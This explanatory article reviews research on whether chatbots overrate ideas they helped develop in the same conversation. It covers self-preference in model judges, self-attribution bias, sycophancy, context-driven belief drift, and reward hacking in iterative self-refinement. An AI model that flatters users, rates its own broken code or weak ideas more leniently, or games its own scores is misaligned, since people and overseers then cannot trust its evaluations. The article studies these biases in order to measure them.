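# How language models judge ideas they helped generate in the same conversation

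## What the model sees when it is asked to judge a shared idea

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let people converse with such a model. People use them to look things up and draft letters, but also to develop ideas. They bring a half-formed theory or plan, work on it with the chatbot over dozens of messages, and then ask the same chatbot, in the same conversation, whether the result is any good. By then it is a co-authored idea, meaning that both the user and the model contributed to it, so the model is reviewing partly its own work and giving the review to its co-author.

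In an invented example, a woman who runs a food bank asks a chatbot why her volunteers leave. She says the ones who quit often seemed over-thanked and under-used. The model suggests that volunteers keep a kind of account, with effort on one side and responsibility on the other, and at turn 8 (a turn is one message, hers or the model's) it calls her observation a real insight. At turn 13 she mentions that students leave every May whatever anyone does, and the model treats them as a special case. At turn 21 she says she hopes to present the idea to her board. By turn 30 the idea has become a framework called the trust ledger, with four stages of disengagement and a summary written by the model. At turn 31 she asks, "Is this any good?" The model calls it strong work and rates it 8 out of 10.

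### How the conversation reaches the model

When asked to judge a shared idea, the model receives a transcript of the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and a few others for developers and tools. Software turns the list into one long string of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers showing where each message begins and whose it is. The string ends with a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, stresses that a chat model is still only continuing a sequence.

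A model's context is all the text it reads before it writes a reply. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide for Claude, each new request must by default include the whole conversation so far. At turn 32, the model therefore rereads everything from turn 1, including its own replies, which are labelled as its own. Newer Claude models also keep the reasoning they wrote before earlier replies, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. In very long conversations, the software summarises or cuts older turns, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT users may not know which parts the model can still read. A conversation of about thirty turns is far too short for this to happen. One 116-turn conversation that researchers used in an experiment came to about 30,000 tokens. At that rate, the food bank conversation would be roughly 8,000 tokens, and current models can read hundreds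 of thousands.

The role labels matter because of how developers train these models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus in which every speaker is someone other than the model. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant by training it further on conversations, often with rewards for replies that solve a task or that human raters prefer. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that this stage typically trains the model only on the assistant's outputs, which breaks the symmetry between the assistant and every other character. Text under the assistant label therefore has a special status for a post-trained model, and it would be surprising if the model always processed it exactly as it processes the user's text.

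The label does not prove who wrote the words, though. The application sets it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let developers send assistant messages that no model produced. Experimenters rely on this. Text in a model's context is on-policy if the model produced it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. Prefilling means inserting text into an assistant turn so that the model treats it as its own. Anthropic uses the term only for text in the last assistant message, which the model then continues. Its newer models don't support this, but they still accept invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation. In the food bank transcript, her turns are off-policy and the model's are on-policy, including the summary at turn 30, where the model put a thought that began as hers into its own words.

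### Five ways the score could rise without merit

At least five features of this situation could inflate the score of 8 even if the framework were poor. They usually occur together, so it helps to ask what change to the conversation should remove each one.

| Possible cause | In the food bank conversation | Change that should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for its own style | The model phrased most of the framework | Someone else rewrites it, keeping the content |
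| Place in the assistant's turn | The summary stands under the assistant label | The same words go into a user turn |
| Commitment to earlier statements | The model praised the idea at turn 8 | The earlier praise comes out |
| Deference to the user | She wants to take it to her board | Nothing shows who is asking or what they hope for |
| One-sided context | Thirty turns build the idea and none looks for a rival | The build-up goes, or an equal weight of criticism joins it |

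Style is one part of self-preference, the tendency of a judge model (a language model used to score or compare texts) to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) summarizes the measurements since 2024 as showing a real but small effect that varies between models and comes largely from style. The effect doesn't require a conversation, and it could persist if the text were moved to a new chat, because the sentences would be the same.

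The label has a separate effect, which Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) isolated in *Self-Attribution Bias* by moving the same words between the assistant's turn and the user's. Commitment to an earlier assessment differs from both. The model could have written the whole framework without ever assessing it, or it could have praised the user's own idea at turn 8. The only pressure would be authorship in the first case and commitment in the second.

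Deference to the user, or sycophancy, means agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy. It can take the form of open praise or of quietly mirroring the user's worldview, a distinction that Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) draw on in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. A model that mirrors the food bank manager's worldview might offer several criticisms of her four stages but never ask whether volunteers keep accounts at all.

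The accumulation of context is the least obvious of the five, since it requires neither authorship nor flattery. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 showed a 54.7% shift in its stated beliefs and Claude 4 Sonnet showed a 24.9% shift. Reading alone had less effect, with long texts on political questions producing a 13.5% shift in GPT-5 and 27.2% in Grok 4. When GPT-5 did its own research on the topic, the shift was only 1.7%. A model that changes its position after hearing an argument may be right to do so, and none of the questions concerned the quality of an idea. But the reading condition shows that stated views can shift even when nobody in the conversation is trying to change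 them.

One-sided context also doesn't always push models in the same direction. In the 116-turn conversation mentioned above, Nicholls and colleagues role-played a user who increasingly believed that the world is a simulation, while GPT-5.0 Instant encouraged him. They then gave five models none, the first 50 or all 116 of those turns. The models had no formal way to tell the assistant's turns from their own. Human raters coded the models' replies to a set of test prompts. As the history grew, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond less safely, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly. Delusion is very different from volunteer management, and a model trained to detect a crisis may not detect the flaws in a weak theory of staff turnover. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a long shared history necessarily makes a model's verdict more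 favorable.

### Two innocent explanations

A high score may also be correct. Thirty turns of work can improve an idea, and if the trust ledger deserved a 5 at turn 8 and deserves an 8 at turn 30, a good reviewer would raise the score.

The conversation may also hold information that a newcomer lacks. The food bank manager has explained her rota, her students and what she means by "responsibility", and a reader who sees only the summary could mark it down for vagueness that the earlier turns had cleared up. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested how much models need the history by removing parts of it from real conversations. Deleting everything before the current message made replies substantially worse. Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often did no harm, and sometimes helped, because models carried errors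 and habits of style forward from their own past replies. The study scored ordinary replies, so it is only indirect evidence about verdicts, but it suggests that the information a reviewer needs would fit in much less space than the full conversation.

### Two ways for a score to be wrong

How much damage inflated scores do depends on which ideas receive them. Calibration is agreement between a judge's confidence or scores and actual outcomes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses a definition under which a calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. For graded outcomes, statisticians compare predicted values with observed ones, as *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* describes for medicine. Discrimination is the ability to score good work above bad work,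 regardless of the exact scores.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its meaning is simpler than its name. Draw one good item and one bad item at random and bet that the good one has the higher score: AUROC is how often the bet wins, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it. With ties counting as half a win,

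AUROC = P(good > bad) + ½ P(good = bad).

A value of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose an expert panel rates four ideas 2, 4, 6 and 8, and regards the last two as good. Four judges then score the same ideas:

| Judge | Bad idea A | Bad idea B | Good idea C | Good idea D | Average excess | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the panel | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Adds 2 to everything | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1.0 |
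| Adds 2 to bad ideas only | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Adds 4 to bad ideas only | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |

The judge that adds two points to everything has poor calibration and perfect discrimination. A user who knows about the bias can subtract two to get the correct scores, and one who doesn't can still use the scores to choose between ideas. A judge that adds points only to bad ideas has both poor calibration and poor discrimination once the additions close the gap between bad and good ideas, and no subtraction can correct its scores. The judge in the last row also adds two points on average, but its scores can't be used to tell good ideas from bad. An experiment that reports only an average rise therefore omits what a user most needs to know, which is whether the scores still separate good ideas from bad ones.

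Partial failures to tell right answers from wrong ones are a serious problem too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that when models' confidence is used to make this distinction for their factual answers, AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers.

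### A test that isolates the bias

To separate bias from the innocent explanations, an experimenter has to keep the idea the same, change only the framing, and compare both ratings with an outside standard. For the trust ledger, the same model would rate the same summary twice, once at turn 32 and once in a new conversation where a user provides the summary with a neutral note of the relevant facts. Experienced volunteer coordinators could supply the standard, but a year's records showing whether the framework predicted who left would be better.

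The model's two scores are hard to interpret without the coordinators' score, which is easy to forget. Suppose the model gives an idea 8 in the original conversation and 6 in a new one. If the coordinators give it 5, the conversation inflated the score. If they give it 8, the same two-point difference means the new score was too low, perhaps because the note left something out. Even a clear result would not show which of the five causes was at work, because a new conversation removes the assistant label, the earlier praise and the thirty turns of build-up all at once.

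*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used a design fairly close to this one. One model acted as both author and judge and revised 23 college application essays five times each. Human annotators and a second copy of the judge scored the drafts without seeing the history. With GPT-3.5, the judge that shared the author's history gave rising scores, while the human scores stalled and then dropped at the last revision. Scores from the copy without the history stayed close to the human scores. GPT-4 also scored the essays higher than the humans did, but the gap was smaller and the human scores for its later drafts rose, so some of the increase reflected real improvement. Both models are now old, and no user took part. The judge with the history had also written the advice that each revision followed, so the effects of accumulated context and commitment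 can't be separated.

Everyday accounts are consistent with this, though they are less controlled. In *Adversarial Co-Thinking* (2026), a researcher who drafted a position paper with several AI tools reports that human readers consistently made substantive criticisms of drafts the tools had praised. This is one person's experience, and the readers may have been better critics than any chatbot, including one that had not taken part in the conversation.

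"Co-authorship bias" would be a natural name for whatever raises the trust ledger's score, but it is not an established, measured effect. Khullar and colleagues measured how models rate actions under different framings, but they say they did not study realistic multi-turn settings. A co-authored idea is also harder to attribute than a block of code written by one model. The user made the observation about over-thanked volunteers, the model supplied the account metaphor, and the four stages grew out of both. It would therefore be wrong to credit the whole summary to her by moving it into a user turn, or to the model by leaving it in the assistant's turn.

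## Do models favour their own work over the work of others?

Models often favour their own work, though probably by less than early studies suggested, and some capable models favour the work of others. Most of the evidence comes from research on automated grading, in which companies and academics use language models to mark the output of other language models. A marker that favours its own output would distort the results. These experiments leave out most of what makes the food bank conversation difficult, since nobody is hoping for praise and the judge has not already given a verdict. This makes them a useful starting point, because they test whether a model overrates its own writing when little else encourages it to.

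### The standard experiment

In a typical study, several models do the same task, such as summarising a news article. One of them then judges the summaries, either scoring each one separately or comparing two and picking the better one, usually without being told who wrote them. Judges also tend to favour a text because of its position, so researchers show each pair in both orders and combine the results.

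Researchers compare a model's judgments with human ratings, checkable answers, or the judgments of other models. Human ratings are expensive, checkable answers exist only for tasks such as mathematics, and other models may share the preferences of the model being tested. The larger studies rely mostly on checkable answers and other models, so their firmest results come from tasks very different from judging a theory of why volunteers leave.

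### Do models prefer text because they recognise it?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether self-preference depends on self-recognition. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then compare their own summaries with those written by the other models and by humans. All three models favoured their own. The researchers could detect this without human ratings, because if two models agree about quality, the rates at which each prefers its own summaries to the other's should add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own only 40% of the time. The totals came to more than 100%, so at least one model in each pair was overrating its own summaries.

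GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition accuracy. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of texts, followed the same trend. The researchers also told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes swapping the names. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name, but only on one of the two collections of articles. Llama 2 showed no clear change on either.

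This suggests that recognition causes preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it. The results were also weaker when the judge saw one summary at a time, which is closer to what a chatbot user does. GPT-4 then rarely identified any text as its own, and Llama 2 gave similar scores to every source. When Llama 2 compared pairs, it switched to the other summary 89% of the time if the researchers reversed the order, so its choices depended mostly on the order of the summaries rather than their content.

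### Is the preference deserved?

A model that does better work should prefer its own work more often. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of this preference is justified, using mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models. The models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, and they chose their own answers more often.

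The researchers then looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. They call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if it is wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose its own mathematics answer in these cases, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. On both kinds of task, stronger models gave fewer wrong answers than weaker ones, but when they were wrong they tended to choose their own answer more often.

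The two results are compatible because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose a model and a rival disagree on 100 problems, and the model is right on 95 of them. It picks its own answer on 92 of those 95, and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong. It is then correct in 92 of the 96 cases where it picked its own answer, or about 96%, even though it also picked its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

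The share of mistakes that a model defends matters more to someone who fears that an idea is bad. A capable model that helped write the trust ledger will probably approve of it, rightly if the ledger is sound and wrongly if it isn't. In terms of the earlier four-judge example, the extra points go to the bad work, which is the pattern that makes a judge worse at telling good work from bad.

### Bias or poor judgement?

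An 86% rate looks like loyalty to one's own work, but it could have a duller cause. A model that got a problem wrong may not understand the problem, and then it may fail to spot a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Both face the same better answer from a third model. The measure is a simple difference:

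excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

A judge that chose at random would vote for its own wrong answer half the time, which earlier methods could count as a 50% bias. It would vote for the other model's wrong answer just as often, so its excess self-preference would be zero. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, the researchers used answers that a panel of other models considered worse than the alternative.

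They applied this baseline to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference the older methods had measured, and the remaining 10.4% went beyond the baseline.

Their abstract adds that 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Each finding is one judge's result on one dataset, such as Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, and 28 of the 54 passed the test. The figure therefore does not mean that 51% of individual votes were biased. A result can also miss significance because the sample is small, so the other 26 do not show that those judges were fair.

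The 89.6% figure also combines judges with very different results. The average reduction in mathematics was 98.8%, but this includes Llama-3.2-3B, a small model whose score fell by 116.7%, meaning that it favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell only from 54.1% to 20.0%. (The starting figure is lower than the 86% above because Roytburg and colleagues averaged vote probabilities, and could use only questions that another model had also got wrong.) On factual questions, an excess of 19.3 points remained for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B. These are among the largest models in the study, and most people now use far more capable ones.

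More of the preference also survived on open-ended tasks, where it fell by 82.6% for translation, 79.2% for following general instructions and 67.6% for truthfulness. For news summaries the preference reversed, and on one collection GPT-4 preferred other models' losing summaries to its own by 22.8 points. But those summaries came from newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better than GPT-4's even though they lost to the same rival. Matching answers by whether they lost is a good control when an answer is simply right or wrong, but a weaker one when quality comes in degrees.

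The reason a model approves of a bad framework affects what the food bank manager should do next. If the model favours its own text, a different model of equal ability should do better. But if it doesn't understand enough to spot the flaw, another model with the same gap in its understanding will miss it too.

The two research groups also disagree about whether written reasoning is an easy fix. Chen and colleagues found that judges defended fewer of their mistakes when they wrote out their reasoning before voting, and that models trained to reason at length defended fewer still. Roytburg and colleagues tested written reasoning against their baseline and found that it helped inconsistently, and that Qwen models often favoured their own work more.

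### Capable judges with a clear bias

Some models favour their own work even though they can tell good work from bad, so poor judgement can't fully explain the preference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all the answers out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point.

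Before bias was measured, each judge had to pass a competence test by choosing the better answer at least 80% of the time on 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. AUROC similarly measures how often the better of two items is ranked higher, but this test used only easy pairs. Thirteen models passed. Several of the others did little better than chance, so a low bias score from them would not be evidence that they judge fairly.

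The researchers then gave each judge pairs of equally good answers, one of them its own, and counted how often it chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. As a baseline, they counted how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer in both orders when both answers came from other models. Of the thirteen competent judges, six favoured their own work by more than 8 percentage points, four disfavoured it by more than that, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest competence score and chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer in 19% of pairs against a baseline of 42%.

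Yang and colleagues call the competent, self-favouring models "Machiavellian judges", but their experiment could not detect the strategy that name suggests. A model can reliably separate excellent answers from poor ones and still favour its own when the choice is close. This bias can also differ between versions of a model. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was almost neutral, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured itself by 23 points.

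The exact sizes may be unreliable. The two scoring models agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66), although the automatic method for grouping answers of equal quality matched three human experts on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. The baseline also corrects for less than the paper suggests. It accounts for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but it would not account for a judge that prefers numbered lists and also writes them, because the arbitrary answers in the baseline would contain fewer lists. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a general preference that the judge's own work happens to satisfy.

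Four high-bias models showed an average of 31.5% less bias when they had to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Asking them to explain their reasoning before choosing sometimes raised their bias slightly.

### Longer conversations with a patient

Nearly all of this research uses single answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) also tested conversations, so it is the closest of these studies to the food bank case. It used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model produced medical advice and judged the advice of all eight, with the names removed and the order shuffled.

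Their main measure keeps the advice fixed and changes the judge:

rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the author's own model

Rank bias is the average rank that outside judges give an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it, where 1 is the best rank. If the judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the rank bias is +2. A strong answer doesn't get a higher rank bias just for being strong, because the model and the judges rank the same text.

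The researchers began with single answers to 620 questions from practising US doctors. All eight judges ranked their own answers too high, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the scoring criteria, the average was almost unchanged at 1.26. According to Ansari and colleagues, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference persists even with objective yes-or-no criteria, so giving a model a checklist may not remove the bias.

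Each model played the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient, each lasting eight turns, four from each side. The researchers also cut the transcripts to two, four and six turns, and had the judges score and rank the doctors at each length, which gave 1,600 judgements per length. The table shows the pooled result next to the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Turns shown | Rank bias, all judges | Rank bias, Opus 5 | Score bias, Opus 5 (0–5 scale) | Rivals Opus 5 ranked below itself |
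|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.57 | +0.10 | −0.53 | 51.6% |
| 4 | +0.53 | +0.46 | −0.26 | 60.9% |
| 6 | +0.62 | +0.64 | −0.16 | 72.9% |
| 8 | +0.61 | +0.47 | −0.14 | 88.4% |

The average bias was about half a place or slightly more at every conversation length, and the differences between lengths could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The trend differed by model, with GPT-5.6 Sol's bias rising from 0.77 places at two turns to 1.20 at eight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's falling from 1.05 to 0.65. The estimated bias was positive for all 32 combinations of model and length, although three estimates were too small to distinguish from zero.

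Scores alone can make a judge look more modest than it is. Opus 5 gave its own consultations lower marks than the outside judges did, but ranked them higher. Both can happen if a judge is strict with everyone. Suppose Opus 5 gives its own consultation 3.9 and every rival 3.6, while the other judges give Opus 5 a 4.1 and some of its rivals a 4.2. Opus 5 has then marked itself down by 0.2 points and still put itself first. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same combination at every length, and GPT-5.6 Terra showed it at all but the longest. The rise in the last column of the table, however, is largely because Opus 5's consultations improved relative to the others as they went on, which the outside judges also noticed.

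The 8 out of 10 for the trust ledger is hard to interpret because it reflects both how strict the model is in general and any favour it shows its own work. Even a 6 wouldn't prove that a model was free of self-preference, since a strict model could favour its own work and still give it a 6. General strictness or generosity would be less likely to distort a ranking against rival explanations.

The length of a text may matter more than who wrote it. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better in the single answers and between 1.66 and 3.00 places better in the consultations. Ranking longer advice higher is not necessarily an error, since it may well be more complete. But an idea that has gained four stages and a summary over thirty turns could rank higher because of its length alone, even if the judge had no part in writing it.

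The bias appeared in the main experiment even though the authors' names were hidden. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the single questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, also describes a small effect of naming the author. Telling Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed its ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10, though the older Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. Most of the medical bias must therefore come from the answers themselves, such as their style, familiar wording or kind of evidence. Judges favoured answers from their model family as a whole by a similar amount.

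Models may also favour answers that match their own opinions. A model that favours a treatment will recommend it, and will then prefer answers that recommend it. The rank measure would count this as self-preference even if the treatment were right, and the study can't rule out that it was, because the doctors haven't finished their blind review of the answers. The same could happen with the trust ledger. A model that rates the idea of a volunteer's account plausible enough to suggest will probably still rate it plausible as a reviewer, even if it doesn't recognise its own words.

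### What happens when the judge took part

The medical study is evidence that showing a model a longer sample of its own work does not consistently increase its self-preference. The judges read two, four, six or eight turns of a finished transcript that appeared among seven others. They had not just been talking to the patient, and the patient was not asking them for a verdict. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether taking part in a conversation for thirty turns would increase self-preference.

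The other experiments have the same limit. The judge usually sees the text in a new prompt, outside the conversation that produced it, and one model wrote the whole text. These studies therefore can't measure how much bias the original conversation adds. Even if the same model, in a new conversation, ranked the unsigned trust ledger only half a place too high among rival explanations, the 8 it gave at turn 32 could be inflated by much more than that, or not at all.

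## The same text rated as the model's own and as someone else's

A model often rates its own work more favourably when the work appears in the model's own turn than when the same text appears in a user's message. Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias. Their experiments are closer to the food bank manager's situation than the grading studies are, because they change only where the text appears in the conversation. The text's style and quality therefore can't explain a change in the score.

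### One text, three framings

The experiments tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The models rated work under three framings, each matching something the food bank manager could do.

| Framing | Where the work stands | What the manager would do |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In a user's message in a new conversation, usually with no author named | Paste the summary into a new chat and ask for a rating |
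| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant message | Ask for a rating after the model has written the summary |
| Same turn | In the same reply as the rating | Ask the model to write the summary and rate it in one go |

Her question at turn 31 fits the previous-turn framing, since the model had written the summary at turn 30.

The researchers also varied whether the judge had really written the work (on-policy) or someone else had (off-policy), to separate the effect of the framing from that of actual authorship.

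### Code that passes or fails its tests

Software repair is the most informative of their tasks because the software's own tests showed whether each repair worked. The researchers used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in software projects, and chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong repairs would be common. Each model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated how likely it was to be correct on a ten-point scale.

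The table gives the AUROC for each framing. The last column converts it to the number of pairs out of 100 that the judge would put in the wrong order, where each pair has one working and one broken patch.

| Judge | Author of the patches | Framing | AUROC | Wrong order, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Baseline | 0.99 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |
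| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Previous turn | 0.99 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Same turn | 0.99 | 1 |

In a new conversation, GPT-5 could tell its working patches from its broken ones almost perfectly. It did this less well when the patches appeared in its own turn, mainly because its ratings of broken patches rose more than its ratings of working ones. Subtracting a constant therefore wouldn't fix the scores. The AUROC was still high, at 0.89, and GPT-5's ratings of its own code remained useful in every framing.

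According to the caption of the relevant chart, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, although one passage in the paper reads as though Sonnet 4 were the judge throughout. The same-turn scores of 0.89 and 0.99 therefore come from different judges, only one of which wrote the code. The gap between them might arise because Sonnet 4 is less sensitive to framing than GPT-5.

### The framing matters most when the work really is the model's own

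Khullar and colleagues had each model rate patches written by every model, including itself. Ratings rose most when a model judged a patch that it had written and that appeared in its own turn. When the researchers put another model's patch there, ratings usually rose much less or not at all.

Real authorship also had little effect without the framing. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the study, Khullar and colleagues pointed out that models showed minimal leniency towards their own patches in the baseline condition. So models judged their own code roughly fairly when it was in a user's message, and did the same for another model's code in the assistant's turn, at least for most pairs of models. The large bias appeared only when a model's own code was in the assistant's turn.

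Models aren't simply more generous in follow-up questions than in fresh requests, because other models' patches didn't gain as much. They also don't simply prefer their own coding style, because they didn't favour it in a new conversation. The judge's ignorance can't fully explain the result either, because the same model gave many of the same broken patches lower ratings when they appeared in a user's message.

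It is unclear what the model is responding to. Khullar and colleagues think that producing the work acts as a commitment that influences the later judgement. One LessWrong reader wondered how much of the effect comes from the process that led up to the work, which is also in the context. The same misleading cues that led GPT-5 to write a particular patch may still make that patch look right when GPT-5 rereads the exchange. If so, the effect doesn't involve anything like loyalty.

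Another reader doubted that the models were good reviewers even at baseline, because GPT-5's patches received, if anything, lower average ratings than those of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. This seems to conflict with an AUROC of 0.99, but ratings can rank one model's patches well and still compare different models badly. The 0.99 therefore shouldn't be taken as a general measure of how well models review code.

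The bias is also easy to miss because it depends on the model having actually written the text. Developers normally test a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples, most of which it didn't write. Such a test could give an AUROC of 0.99 for a reviewer that reaches only 0.89 on work it has just produced. A chatbot's good record of judging other people's plans is therefore weak evidence of how it will judge a plan it has just helped to write.

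### Saying "you wrote this" has a small effect

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written insecure code affected its ratings less than placing the code in the assistant's turn. In one comparison, they kept each patch in a user's message and varied only the statement about its author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the message attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. When the same patches appeared in the assistant's turn, the models that had written them rated them as considerably safer.

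Several tests on newer models also found that judges have no general preference for work labelled with their own name. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave four of his own documents to Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and changed only the filename in the prompt, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Across 10,944 ratings, each out of 10, Gemini rated documents with its own name 0.05 points higher on average than those with a rival's name. GPT rated documents with its own name 0.04 points lower, and Claude 0.10 points lower. *The Quiet Bundling*, an online essay about coding agents, similarly reports no meaningful preference for the judge's own name when 25 pieces of code were labelled as the work of Claude, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or a human, or left unlabelled.

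However, small averages can hide large effects on particular documents. Compared with a rival's name, Claude's own name lowered the score of Popov's book chapter by 0.56 points and raised that of his sample exam answer by 0.75. The effect also depended on how the document was delivered. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, the Claude label raised the score by about 0.7 points through one route, made no difference through another, and lowered it by about 0.3 when the text was uploaded as a file. A single test of a label on one idea may therefore show a sizeable change that doesn't generalize.

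Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence on the other side in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had made a selection. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Each selection was labelled either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and some of the labels were false. All ten models gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by 0.43 points on average. Who had actually made the selection had no detectable effect on the scores.

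Some of that gap came from lower scores for selections labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 scored these 0.34 points lower than unlabelled selections, and scored those labelled as its own about the same as unlabelled ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored selections labelled as its own 0.28 points higher than unlabelled ones, and those labelled as another model's about the same.

Chae and colleagues then repeated the test with research proposals, which are much more like the trust ledger than code is. Another model first rewrote all the proposals in a common style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. These changes fall within the half-point range that Khullar and colleagues found for code. The main difference is that Chae and colleagues found a consistent direction, perhaps because judgements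 of novelty and excitement leave more room for such cues than judgements of code do.

A shift of 0.2 points is too small to turn a 6 into an 8. If the food bank manager's conversation inflated the score by two points, the cause would have to be something with a larger effect than the model's knowledge that it was a co-author.

### More reasoning did not reliably help

Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, but this may not remove the bias. Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of room to reason before it rated the harmfulness of code, and found no consistent improvement. In some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning grew longer. The researchers suggest that this is because long reasoning makes the whole exchange less like the model's usual output. If so, the extra thought itself may not be what reduced the bias.

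The result comes from one model on one task, and models have improved since. But it is evidence against the idea that the bias is just a hasty first impression. Asking the chatbot to "think carefully" about the trust ledger would not change where the ledger appears in the conversation.

### Essays, answers and multiple-choice questions

The evidence is less clear outside code. Khullar and colleagues had models rate the harmfulness of essays about ethical dilemmas and found that when an essay was presented as the model's own, ratings became more lenient more often than they became harsher. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that 57% of ratings became more lenient in the previous-turn framing, 15% became harsher and 28% stayed the same. But the text of that version puts the lenient share at about a third, so the exact figure is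 uncertain.

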